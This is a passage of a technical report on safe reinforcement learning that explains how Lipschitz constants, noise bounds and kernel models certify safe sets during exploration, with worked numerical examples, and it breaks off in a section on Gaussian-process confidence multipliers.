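# Safe reinforcement learning with provable constraint satisfaction: how noise bounds and Lipschitz constants certify safe sets

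## Safety during learning, and why it needs assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the learner observes the state of a system (such as a drone's position and speed), chooses an action and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. To find good actions, the learner has to try some whose results it cannot predict. This exploration uses only computing time in a simulator, but it can crash a real drone.

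Safe reinforcement learning with provable constraint satisfaction uses proofs to keep exploration safe under stated assumptions. An engineer usually assumes limits on how fast an unknown function can change and how large the noise can be. From these assumptions and the data so far, the method computes a certified safe set, which contains the states, actions or controller settings that are safe for every function that fits both the assumptions and the data. The learner then explores only inside that set. Both the size of the set and whether everything in it is actually safe depend on the assumptions.

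### The setting

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ If $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + v_t, \qquad \|v_t\| \le w.$$

The function $f$ is the dynamics, which the learner does not know or knows only roughly. The term $v_t$ is a disturbance, a push that the model of the dynamics does not explain, and $w$ is the disturbance bound. A safety function $g$ gives every state a number, and a state is safe when $g(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is the safety threshold. For a drone, $g$ could be the distance to the nearest wall and $h$ half a metre. Where $g$ is unknown too, the learner gets a noisy reading of it at the states it visits:

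$$y_t = g(x_t) + e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le E.$$

Papers differ in what they treat as unknown. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) takes the dynamics as known and the safety function as unknown; *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) does the opposite. In a third version, the input to $g$ is a list of controller settings. Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also covers this case. Each experiment flies the robot with one choice of settings, and $g$ can be the smallest distance to an obstacle along the flight.

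The constraint $g(x_t) \ge h$ must hold at every step of training, so every intermediate policy must be safe, as well as the final one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* adds that a learner cannot meet this requirement by ending the experiment just before the state becomes unsafe. A car sliding towards a barrier, for example, keeps sliding after data collection ends. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) allows poor performance in any training episode but requires safety in all of them.

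### Limits on expected cost

Many of the best-known algorithms under the name "safe reinforcement learning" solve a weaker problem. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, attached a cost $C$ to each transition and required

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $\gamma$, a little below 1, discounts later steps. This limits an average. A robot that crashes in one episode out of 100, at a cost of 50, and otherwise costs nothing has an expected cost of at most 0.5, and it satisfies a limit of $d = 1$ while crashing indefinitely.

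Their algorithm, CPO, does try to respect the limit at each update. It keeps the new policy close to the old one, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of at most $\eta$, and the proof then gives

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. The denominator makes the bound loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $A_{\max} = 0.1$, the permitted excess is about 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost can never exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so for these values the bound excludes nothing. The practical version also relies on samples and linear approximations. Achiam and colleagues expected it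 to take bad steps sometimes, so they included a recovery update that lowers the cost and ignores the reward when no nearby policy meets the limit. In their simulated locomotion tasks, CPO tracked the limit closely, which is a good result for a constraint on average cost, but the learner still takes the unsafe steps that the limit allows.

Primal-dual methods, the baseline for comparison, have a weaker guarantee, because only the policy at convergence is sure to meet the cost limit. They penalize cost, increasing the penalty's weight when the policy exceeds the limit and decreasing it otherwise. The weight increases only after a violation has happened, and on one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost rose sharply once the robot had learned to run, around iteration 350.

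Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven ways to write a safety constraint. Four of them show the range, with $c_t$ as the cost at step $t$ and $\xi$ as the limit:

| Constraint | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le \xi$ | Rare disasters, if most episodes are clean |
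| Joint chance constraint | $P(\text{any unsafe state in the episode}) \le \xi$ | Violations in a fraction $\xi$ of episodes |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | $P(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le \xi) = 1$ | Some cost in every episode, up to the budget |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for all $t$ | No step above the limit, except with probability zero |

The last row matches the setting of this report, provided that it holds for every policy the learner runs during training. The rows are related because the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps therefore also caps the chance of any violation at 1%, while a limit of 25 puts no useful cap on that chance.

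### Why data alone certifies nothing new

Suppose a cart runs along a track and its safety function must stay at or above $h = 1$. The cart has visited every position from 0 to 2 metres, and a perfect sensor has read 5 at each one. The function could equal 5 along the whole track, or it could drop to −10 immediately after 2 metres. Both possibilities fit the readings, so the readings alone cannot show whether 2.01 metres is safe.

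Assuming only that $g$ is continuous helps very little, since a continuous function can fall from 5 to −10 within a millimetre. The proof needs a numerical limit on how fast $g$ can change. If $g$ can change by at most 2 per metre, then at position $x$ beyond 2 metres its value is at least $5 - 2(x - 2)$, which stays at or above 1 up to 4 metres. If the limit is 8 per metre, the certified stretch ends at 2.5 metres. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed limit.

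In general, let $\mathcal{F}_n$ be the set of all functions that satisfy the assumptions and agree with the first $n$ measurements. The certified safe set is

$$S_n = \{x : g'(x) \ge h \ \text{ for every } g' \in \mathcal{F}_n\}.$$

With no assumptions, $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains every function through the data, and $S_n$ contains only the visited points whose values were high enough. If the readings are noisy and the noise has no bound, even these points cannot be certified. Each assumption removes functions from $\mathcal{F}_n$ and can enlarge $S_n$, but if it removes the true function, the safety proof no longer applies to the real system. Even when the assumptions hold, the method can be conservative, meaning that it certifies less than what is safe. For example, if the true function equals 5 everywhere, the cart is safe at 10 metres, but the method still stops it at 4.

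The same difficulty affects the dynamics. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) call safe learning of this kind impossible without further assumptions, because in a discontinuous system a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour. Visited and unvisited states can also be linked without assuming smoothness. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) used a probability distribution over possible environments that allowed the uncertainty at different states to be correlated. Treating each state's uncertainty as independent makes the computation easier, but then visiting one state gives no information about its neighbours. In their simulations, a sensor provided the link by measuring the height of terrain before the vehicle drove onto it.

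### The assumptions and sets, defined

A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous with Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The cart's limit of 2 per metre is such a constant. A Lipschitz function can have kinks but not jumps. Some continuous functions are not Lipschitz, such as $\sqrt{x}$, whose slope grows without limit near zero. Most of the theory takes $L$ as given. For example, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* assumes known constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost.

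Bounded noise never exceeds $E$ in size. A distance sensor with $E = 0.1$ metres that reads 3 metres puts the true distance between 2.9 and 3.1. Sub-Gaussian noise has no largest value, but large errors have to be rare. In the definition that Berkenkamp uses, a random error $X$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if

$$P(|X| > s) \le \exp(1 - s^2/\sigma^2) \quad \text{for all } s \ge 0,$$

so an error above $3\sigma$ has a probability of at most $e^{-8}$, or about 3 in 10,000. Noise with bound $E$ meets this condition with $\sigma = E$: up to $s = E$ the right-hand side is at least 1, and beyond that the left-hand side is zero. Statistical methods also want the noise to average to zero. A sensor that always reads 0.1 metres too high obeys the bound, yet averaging a thousand of its readings brings the estimate no closer to the truth, whereas independent zero-mean errors would largely cancel.

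Measurement noise, such as blur in a camera image, makes a drone's sensor readings less accurate, whereas a disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind, moves the drone itself. More data can reduce the uncertainty that measurement noise causes about a fixed function, but it can't make the next gust smaller, so every prediction must account for $w$, however long the system runs.

The initial safe set $S_0$ is a set of states or settings known to be safe before learning begins. For a car, it might be standing still or creeping along the middle of the lane. Without $S_0$, there is no known value at time zero from which to extend a Lipschitz bound, and *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* points out that the first action would be unconstrained. The assumption is fairly weak. Berkenkamp allows the starting policy to perform arbitrarily badly and to be safe only in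 a small region, which usually doesn't contain the best safe behaviour.

An invariant set is one that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given policy. For example, a car that drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 6 metres from the wall it has broken no constraint, but it will crash whatever it does. The states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance form an invariant set under full braking. The definition has to specify a policy because a safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state, as Moldovan and Abbeel showed with a small example.

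The reachable set contains all states the system could be in after a given time, under any allowed disturbance and model error. A cart at 2 metres that moves 1 metre per step, with $w = 0.1$, is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres after one step and between 4.7 and 5.3 metres after three.

### What a guarantee covers

The phrase "provably safe" covers results of very different strength. With hard bounds $E$ and $w$, a proof can be deterministic: no run that obeys the bounds breaks the constraint. Sub-Gaussian noise generally rules this out, because a sufficiently unlucky series of readings can mislead any method. The result then holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where the engineer chooses the failure probability $\delta$, for instance 0.05. (Moldovan and Abbeel use the same letter for the probability of success.)

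A probabilistic error bound can hold pointwise, for one input fixed in advance, or uniformly, for all inputs at once. If each of 1,000 grid points has a separate 95% bound, on average 50 of the bounds are wrong. The learner adds to the risk because it moves to points whose lower bound exceeds the safety threshold, and a bound that is too high is more likely to exceed it. Safe exploration therefore needs a uniform bound. On a finite grid, the simplest method is to allow each point a failure probability of only $\delta/1000$, which keeps the total at or below $\delta$. The bound also has to hold across repeated updates. Allowing round $n$ a total failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ works, since these values sum to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds.

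A similar problem arises over time, because a method that checks only the next step would certify the car as safe at 7 metres from the wall if that step ends at 6. Berkenkamp objects that schemes that check constraints over one or any finite number of predicted steps do not ensure that a safe action will exist later. An all-time guarantee typically also needs an invariant set and a backup policy that keeps the system inside it. A high probability of safety at each step does not ensure safety over a long run either. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that 10,000 steps are all safe is about 0.00005.

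The main safety theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, after every update, the certified region lies inside the region from which the true system stays safe forever and returns to its goal. This guarantee requires dynamics without random disturbance, Lipschitz continuity with constants used in the calculation, a statistical model with a uniform error bound, and a starting policy that already stabilises the system near the goal.

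### Early work

Control engineers had spent decades proving that systems stay within limits before Perkins and Barto (2002) applied the practice to learning agents in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the learner a set of hand-designed controllers, built around an energy-like quantity that keeps falling (a Lyapunov function), and let it learn when to switch among them. Any order of switching was safe, so the proof needed no assumption about the learning algorithm. On a simulated robot arm, the highest penalty in a single test trial was 2,412 with this restriction and 244,510 without it, although the unrestricted learner had a somewhat lower average penalty by the end (284 against 320). But they assumed known dynamics, and they conceded that someone who knows the dynamics can train in simulation, where safety is not an issue. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped that assumption.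 They counted a policy as safe if the agent could return home with a chosen probability whenever someone recalled it. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general (no efficient algorithm is known), so they enforced a stricter condition that they could compute. In a simulation of a 2-by-1-kilometre patch of Mars, exploration at a safety level of 0.98 gained more than twice as much information about the terrain as unrestricted exploration, which soon got stuck in a crater. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) later listed safe exploration as an open problem in AI safety and described it as arguably the most studied one. Engineers can often hard-code an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, but this works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. The alternatives it listed included exploring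 freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, and limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy can recover. Present methods use both, with the certified safe set as the region and the backup policy as the trusted policy.

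## Bounding an unknown function with a slope limit and a noise limit

The simplest certified safe sets need only two numbers, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a measurement noise bound $E$. Let $f$ be an unknown real-valued function. Below, $f$ is usually the safety function and its input $x$ is a controller setting, so the learner can try any certified setting next without first having to steer the system to it.

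### The bound and its proof

Suppose the learner measures $f$ at a point $z$ and reads $y$. The noise bound puts $f(z)$ between $y - E$ and $y + E$. Between $z$ and another point $x$, the function can change by at most $L\|x - z\|$. Together these give

$$y - E - L\|x - z\| \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; y + E + L\|x - z\|,$$

which completes the proof. The result is deterministic, and it is also a uniform bound, since both assumptions hold at all inputs at once. It doesn't matter how the learner chose $z$ or how often it updates the bound, so there is no failure probability to divide among points and rounds.

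With $n$ readings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at points $z_1, \dots, z_n$, every one of these inequalities holds, so the learner can use the tightest at each $x$:

$$\ell_n(x) = \max_i \big(y_i - E - L\|x - z_i\|\big), \qquad u_n(x) = \min_i \big(y_i + E + L\|x - z_i\|\big).$$

On a graph, each reading puts the tip of a cone at height $y_i - E$, with sides that fall at slope $L$, and $\ell_n$ follows whichever cone is highest. A point is certified when $\ell_n(x) \ge h$. A single reading therefore certifies everything within the radius

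$$r = \frac{y - E - h}{L},$$

and the certified safe set is a union of balls around measured points, together with the initial safe set $S_0$. If the learner takes its next measurement inside this set, that measurement is safe and may add another ball. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, prove the safety of a whole run in this way, by induction from $S_0$.

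The noise limit $E$ can also vary with place and time, and can differ for errors in the two directions. Only readings that are too high threaten safety, so if a sensor can read 0.2 too low but never more than 0.05 too high, the lower bound needs only $E = 0.05$. $E$ can also cover uncertainty about the input. If the learner knows $z$ only to within a distance $\rho$, the value at the true point can differ from the value at the recorded one by up to $L\rho$, so $E$ has to increase by $L\rho$.

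### Set-membership identification

Control engineers developed this bound for system identification, the task of modeling systems from measurements. The usual approach picks a type of formula, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and fits its coefficients. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) instead assumed only limits on the gradient of $f$ and on the noise, and kept every function consistent with those limits and the data. These functions form the set called $\mathcal{F}_n$ earlier, and the method is named set-membership identification after this set.

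In their setting, $f$ predicts a system's next output from its recent inputs and outputs, so the error in each reading includes any disturbance that acted on the system during that step. If the sensor is perfect and the disturbance is bounded by $w$, the formula holds with $E = w$. But a bound on the next output, rather than on $f$ itself, has to allow for $w$ a second time, because the next disturbance adds to the one already included in the old reading.

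Milanese and Novara proved that $\ell_n$ and $u_n$ are the tightest bounds that the assumptions allow. For Lipschitz functions the argument is short. The function $\ell_n$ is a maximum of cones with slope $L$, so it is itself Lipschitz with constant $L$. It also passes within $E$ of every reading, provided that the readings don't contradict the assumptions. It is therefore one of the functions that could be the truth. A method that certified a point where $\ell_n(x) < h$ would be wrong if $f$ happened to equal $\ell_n$. (Milanese and Novara worked with smooth functions, which excludes the kinks in $\ell_n$, but smooth functions can come as close to it as one likes.)

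So the set where $\ell_n(x) \ge h$ is the certified safe set $S_n$ defined earlier, and certifying a larger set requires more data or stronger assumptions. For example, if we know from physics that $f$ always increases with $x$, a single reading that certifies one point as safe also certifies every point to its right.

The midpoint $\tfrac12(\ell_n + u_n)$ is also the best single estimate of $f$ in the worst case, with an error of at most half the gap between the bounds. Milanese and Novara's result is stronger than the one common in approximation theory, because it minimises the guaranteed error for the particular data at hand, whereas the common one minimises the error under the least favourable function and noise. They note that methods optimal only in the weaker sense can do arbitrarily worse on given data. The midpoint is of little use for safety, however, since the true function may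 lie well below it.

In numerical analysis, the same formulas are called Lipschitz interpolation. Beliakov (2005), in *Programming library liblip for multivariate scattered data interpolation*, implemented them for exact data, with options for functions that are known to increase or to stay within given limits. Without noise, the error is at most $L$ times the largest distance from any input to its nearest data point.

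Calliess (2014), in *Conservative decision-making and inference in uncertain dynamical systems*, extended the approach to Hölder continuous functions, which satisfy

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller $\alpha$ also admits $\sqrt{x}$, which meets the condition with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L = 1$. The certified radius becomes $\big((y - E - h)/L\big)^{1/\alpha}$. If $y - E - h = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.1 for $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.01 for $\alpha = 1/2$, so the weaker assumption greatly reduces the radius near the safety threshold, where radii are already small. Calliess (2017) later defended worst-case bounds of this kind in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, arguing that data collected by a controller typically violate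 the usual statistical assumptions.

### A worked example

Let the true function be $f(x) = 1 - x^2$ for settings from 0 to 1.5, with threshold $h = 0$, so settings up to 1 are safe. The learner doesn't know the formula, but it knows that $x = 0$ is safe, that $E = 0.05$ and that $L = 3$, the steepest slope on the interval, reached at $x = 1.5$. Suppose the noise happens to be zero every time, although the learner can't know this. The learner always measures at the farthest certified setting. The first five measurements, rounded to three decimals, are as follows.

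| Measurement | Setting $z$ | Reading $y$ | Certified radius | New certified edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.900 | 0.283 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.197 | 0.797 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.365 | 0.105 | 0.902 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 0.187 | 0.046 | 0.947 |

The steps get shorter because the readings fall towards the threshold. The edge approaches the setting where $y = h + E$, which is $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$, and never reaches 1. At 0.975 the learner reads 0.05, which is consistent with a true value of 0. Neither more measurements of the same kind nor a smaller valid $L$ can remove this margin. With $E = 0.1$ the limit would be 0.949.

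A certified setting can have a true value of exactly $h$, and negative noise can then push the reading below $h$, which looks like a violation. Where such a reading would trigger an emergency stop, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$. The wider margin prevents these false alarms but excludes more of the safe region.

As long as the learner can measure anywhere, $L$ does not change the limit of 0.975, but it affects how quickly the edge approaches it. Near the limit, each measurement multiplies the remaining distance by about $1 - s/L$, where $s = 1.95$ is the actual steepness of $f$ there. The factor is 0.35 for $L = 3$ and 0.675 for $L = 6$.

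Many implementations allow only settings on a grid, and an excessive $L$ then also shrinks the region the learner can certify. With a grid spacing of 0.05, the learner needs a radius of at least 0.05 to certify the next setting, so it stops as soon as $y - E - h$ is less than $0.05L$. For $L = 3$, it measures at 0, 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The last reading is 0.19, which gives a radius of $0.14/3 = 0.047$, slightly less than the 0.05 needed to certify 0.95.

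| Assumed $L$ | Measurements to come within 0.01 of the limit, without a grid | Last certified setting on a grid of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.85 |
| 30 | about 80 | 0 (never starts) |
| 0.9 (false) | not applicable | 1.05 after one measurement, which is unsafe |

With $L = 30$, the first radius is $0.95/30 = 0.032$, less than one grid step. A finer spacing of 0.01 would let the learner start, but the learner would still stop at 0.81. With $L = 0.9$, the first reading appears to certify everything up to 1.056. That range includes the grid setting 1.05, where the true value is about −0.10.

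An engineer who looks only at the midpoint estimate can easily miss an overestimated $L$. Maddalena and Jones (2020), in *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates*, showed that as $L$ grows, this estimate approaches a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the value measured at the closest data point. The estimate always stays within the range of the readings and can look reasonable even as the bounds move apart in proportion to $L$ and the certified set shrinks towards the measured points.

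### Repeating a measurement

It seems natural to deal with noise by measuring the same setting many times. Under a hard noise bound alone, $n$ readings at one point give

$$\max_i y_i - E \;\le\; f(z) \;\le\; \min_i y_i + E.$$

Only the highest and lowest readings matter. The width of this interval is $2E$ minus the spread between them, so it shrinks toward zero only if the noise comes close to both $+E$ and $-E$. At the setting 0.95, where the true value is 0.0975, two readings with errors of −0.04 and +0.04 confine the value to between 0.0875 and 0.1075. If the errors never exceed 0.01 in size but $E$ is still set to 0.05, the interval stays at least 0.08 wide however many readings are taken. For the same assumed $E$, the better sensor therefore gives the worse bound. The engineer can get a tighter bound from the better sensor only by justifying a smaller $E$.

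The lower bound, which decides safety, tightens when the noise comes close to just one of the extremes, $+E$, because the highest reading minus $E$ is then close to the true value. The margin in the worked example was permanent because the noise was always zero. If the errors sometimes came near +0.05 and the learner repeated its measurements, the certified edge could move past 0.975 towards 1.

How fast this happens depends on how often large errors occur. For noise spread evenly between $-E$ and $+E$, the average gap between the true value and the lower bound after $n$ readings is $2E/(n+1)$. With $E = 0.05$, that is 0.01 after nine readings and 0.001 after 99. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) covers more general noise, using an exponent to describe how much of the probability lies near the extremes, and derives a convergence rate from it. Uniform noise and a normal distribution cut off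 at fixed limits have the same exponent, but the cut-off normal distribution may have far less probability near its limits and so need many more readings.

Averaging offers another way to reduce the noise term, but it requires independent errors that average to zero, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, average all readings within a distance $\lambda$ of the input, giving more weight to closer ones. If the weights add up to $\kappa > 1$, their error bound is

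$$L\lambda + 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{1+\kappa}\,/\,\delta\big)}{\kappa}}.$$

The first term covers the change in $f$ over the distance $\lambda$, and the second covers the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.05$ and a failure probability $\delta = 0.05$, the noise term is 0.065 with $\kappa = 10$, which is worse than the hard bound from a single reading. It falls to 0.023 with $\kappa = 100$ and to 0.008 with $\kappa = 1000$. Averaging therefore helps when large errors are rare and readings are plentiful. The proof of the noise term covers only one input and one round at a time, so on its own it doesn't give a bound that holds for all inputs and rounds at once.

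*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) extends set-membership identification to sub-Gaussian noise with no hard limit. Its method uses a finite number of samples to construct a set that contains the true parameters of a nonlinear system with high probability.

### How data can refute the assumptions

The bounds for two readings can contradict each other. If $y_i - E - L\|z_i - z_j\|$ is greater than $y_j + E$, the first reading requires a value at $z_j$ that the second rules out. Some pair of readings does this exactly when

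$$|y_i - y_j| > L\,\|z_i - z_j\| + 2E.$$

If any pair of data points violates the limit, no function satisfies both assumptions, and at least one of $L$ and $E$ is too small. If no pair violates it, at least one function fits. Milanese and Novara proved essentially this equivalence, so the pairwise check detects any conflict between the data and the chosen $L$ and $E$. But it can't show which of them is wrong, since raising either one far enough removes the conflict. Milanese and Novara plot the smallest acceptable $L$ for each noise bound, and the engineer has to pick a point on or above that surface.

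Novara, Nicolì and Calafiore (2019), in *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces*, call assumptions "falsified" when no function fits and "validated" when at least one does. Milanese and Novara acknowledge that "validated" assumptions can still be false. In the worked example, with $E$ fixed at 0.05, the six grid readings from 0 to 0.90 rule out every $L$ below about 1.16. They don't rule out $L = 1.2$, but with that value the reading at 0.55 would certify settings up to 1.09, where the function's true value is about −0.19.

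The refutation can also come only after the learner has tried an unsafe setting. When the learner with $L = 0.9$ moves to 1.05, it measures −0.1025. This differs from its first reading by 1.1025, but the assumptions allow a difference of at most $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 = 1.045$, so the data refute $L = 0.9$. Any reading below $h - E$ at a certified point contradicts the assumptions. At the outer edge of a ball, a reading of at least $h - E$ is consistent with the measurement that certified the point. If safe data are available, an engineer can use this consistency test to reject bad constants before a run, but passing it is no reason to trust them.

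### Why the number of samples explodes with dimension

The certified set is a union of balls, so certifying a whole region requires enough balls to cover it. The region's covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that covers it. Suppose the true value exceeds the threshold by at most $m$ anywhere in the region. A reading is at most $E$ above the true value, so $y - E - h$ is at most $m$, and no ball can have a radius above $m/L$.

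If $m = 0.3$ and $L = 3$, the radius is at most 0.1. For a cube with sides of length 1, dividing the cube's volume by the volume of one ball gives a minimum number of measurements. The minimum is 5 in one dimension, 32 in two, about 194,000 in six and about 750 billion in 12, the usual number of state variables for a quadrotor drone (position, orientation and their rates of change). In two or more dimensions, the number needed is higher because the balls must overlap to cover the cube. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of two halves the radius and multiplies the minimum by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which is a factor of 2 for one controller setting and 4,096 for 12 state variables.

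Computing time is less of an obstacle. To check one input, the learner compares it with each reading, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of readings, as Beliakov notes for the explicit formula. A grid over all inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Fiedler and colleagues report that methods that depend on one become impractical above about three dimensions. They avoid the grid by searching inside the balls directly, which makes it feasible to choose the next measurement in higher dimensions. Each measurement still certifies only one small ball, so in practice a learner can certify a small neighbourhood or a narrow path towards better settings, but not a large region, unless it assumes more about the function than a limit on its slope.

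## Error bounds from kernel and Gaussian process models

At each input, a Lipschitz bound uses only the reading that gives the tightest limit. A Gaussian process (GP) model combines all readings into one estimate, so two nearby readings can reveal a slope and repeated readings can average out noise. But GP error bounds require assuming more about the function than a limit on its slope, and often more about the noise than a limit on its size.

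### Gaussian process regression

A GP is a collection of random variables, one for each input, and any finite number of them have a joint normal distribution. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Values at inputs much closer together than the lengthscale $\ell$ are almost equal, while values several lengthscales apart are almost independent.

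Suppose the learner has readings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(z_i, z_j)$ and $k_n(x)$ the vector with entries $k(z_i, x)$. With a prior mean of zero, the model first computes a weight for each reading and then a mean and a variance:

$$a(x) = (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x), \qquad \mu_n(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top a(x).$$

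The engineer chooses $\tau$, the noise level the model assumes, which may differ from the real noise level. Far from the data, all weights approach zero, so the mean approaches 0 and, for the kernel above, $\sigma_n$ approaches 1.

If $f$ were a random draw from this GP and the readings had independent normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$, then at any one input $f(x)$ would lie within $1.96\,\sigma_n(x)$ of the mean with a probability of 95%. But a robot has one fixed safety function, and the 95% is an average over functions drawn from the GP. For example, before the first reading the interval is ±1.96 everywhere, so a function that equals 3 at some input lies outside it there on every run. Fiedler and colleagues point out that in safe exploration only the data are random, and that the GP variance is a pointwise measure, so it does not supply the uniform bound that the learner needs.

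### The RKHS norm bound and what it implies

To get a guarantee for a fixed function, the theory keeps the formulas for $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ but replaces the random draw with a limit on the function's complexity. Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x_i, x)$, and their limits. The RKHS norm of such a sum is

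$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}.$$

The assumption is that $f$ belongs to this space and that $\|f\|_k \le B$ for a known $B$.

The norm is large for functions that change abruptly. Among all functions that equal +1 at one input and −1 at another, the smallest possible norm is 2.25 if the inputs are one lengthscale apart and 20 if they are a tenth of a lengthscale apart. A norm bound therefore implies a continuity limit. In an RKHS, $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f$ with $k(\cdot, x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

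$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel, the right-hand side is at most $(B/\ell)\,\|x - x'\|$, so $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L = B/\ell$. For the rougher kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|/\ell)$, the bound is only $B\sqrt{2\|x - x'\|/\ell}$, a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2. By the same argument, $|f(x)| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ before any measurement.

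Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give a short proof of the bound for exact readings. Let $s$ be the function of smallest norm that passes through all $n$ readings. It equals $\mu_n$ with $\tau = 0$. To pass through the true value at a new input $x$ as well, a function needs a squared norm of at least

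$$\|s\|_k^2 + \frac{(f(x) - \mu_n(x))^2}{\sigma_n^2(x)}.$$

The true function passes through all these points, and its squared norm is at most $B^2$. Rearranging gives

$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \sigma_n(x)\sqrt{B^2 - \|s\|_k^2}.$$

Let $\ell = 1$ and $B = 3$, so that $L = 3$, and suppose exact readings at 0 and 0.1 both equal 1. At 0.2, the cone bound guarantees a value of at least 0.70, and the kernel bound guarantees at least 0.95. The kernel bound is tighter because the RKHS assumption also limits how quickly the slope can change, and two readings are enough to estimate the slope. But extrapolating from them amplifies noise. The weights of the two readings are about −0.99 and 1.98, so with a noise bound of $E = 0.05$ the errors can shift the prediction by up to 0.15. The guaranteed value then drops to about 0.80 for the kernel bound and 0.65 for the cone bound.

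The assumption that the function's RKHS norm is at most $B$ is stronger than it may appear. A function with a kink lies outside the squared exponential RKHS. Maddalena and colleagues note that this space contains a function arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including one with a kink. However, ever closer approximations to the kinked function have ever larger norms, so no finite $B$ covers them all. Random draws from the GP also fall outside the RKHS with probability one. The Bayesian model and the norm bound therefore make incompatible assumptions about the function, even though they share the same formulas.

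### Confidence multipliers for sub-Gaussian noise

With noisy readings, the usual bound has the form

$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } n, \text{ with probability at least } 1 - \delta.$$

A point $x$ is certified as safe when $\mu_n(x) - \beta_n\sigma_n(x) \ge h$. The papers on kernel bounds define noise $e$ as sub-Gaussian if $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda e)] \le \exp(\lambda^2 R^2/2)$ for every real $\lambda$, which implies that the noise has zero mean. Zero-mean noise with $|e| \le E$ satisfies this condition with $R = E$.

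In analyses of safe exploration, the most common multiplier comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017). As Fiedler and colleagues restate it,

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

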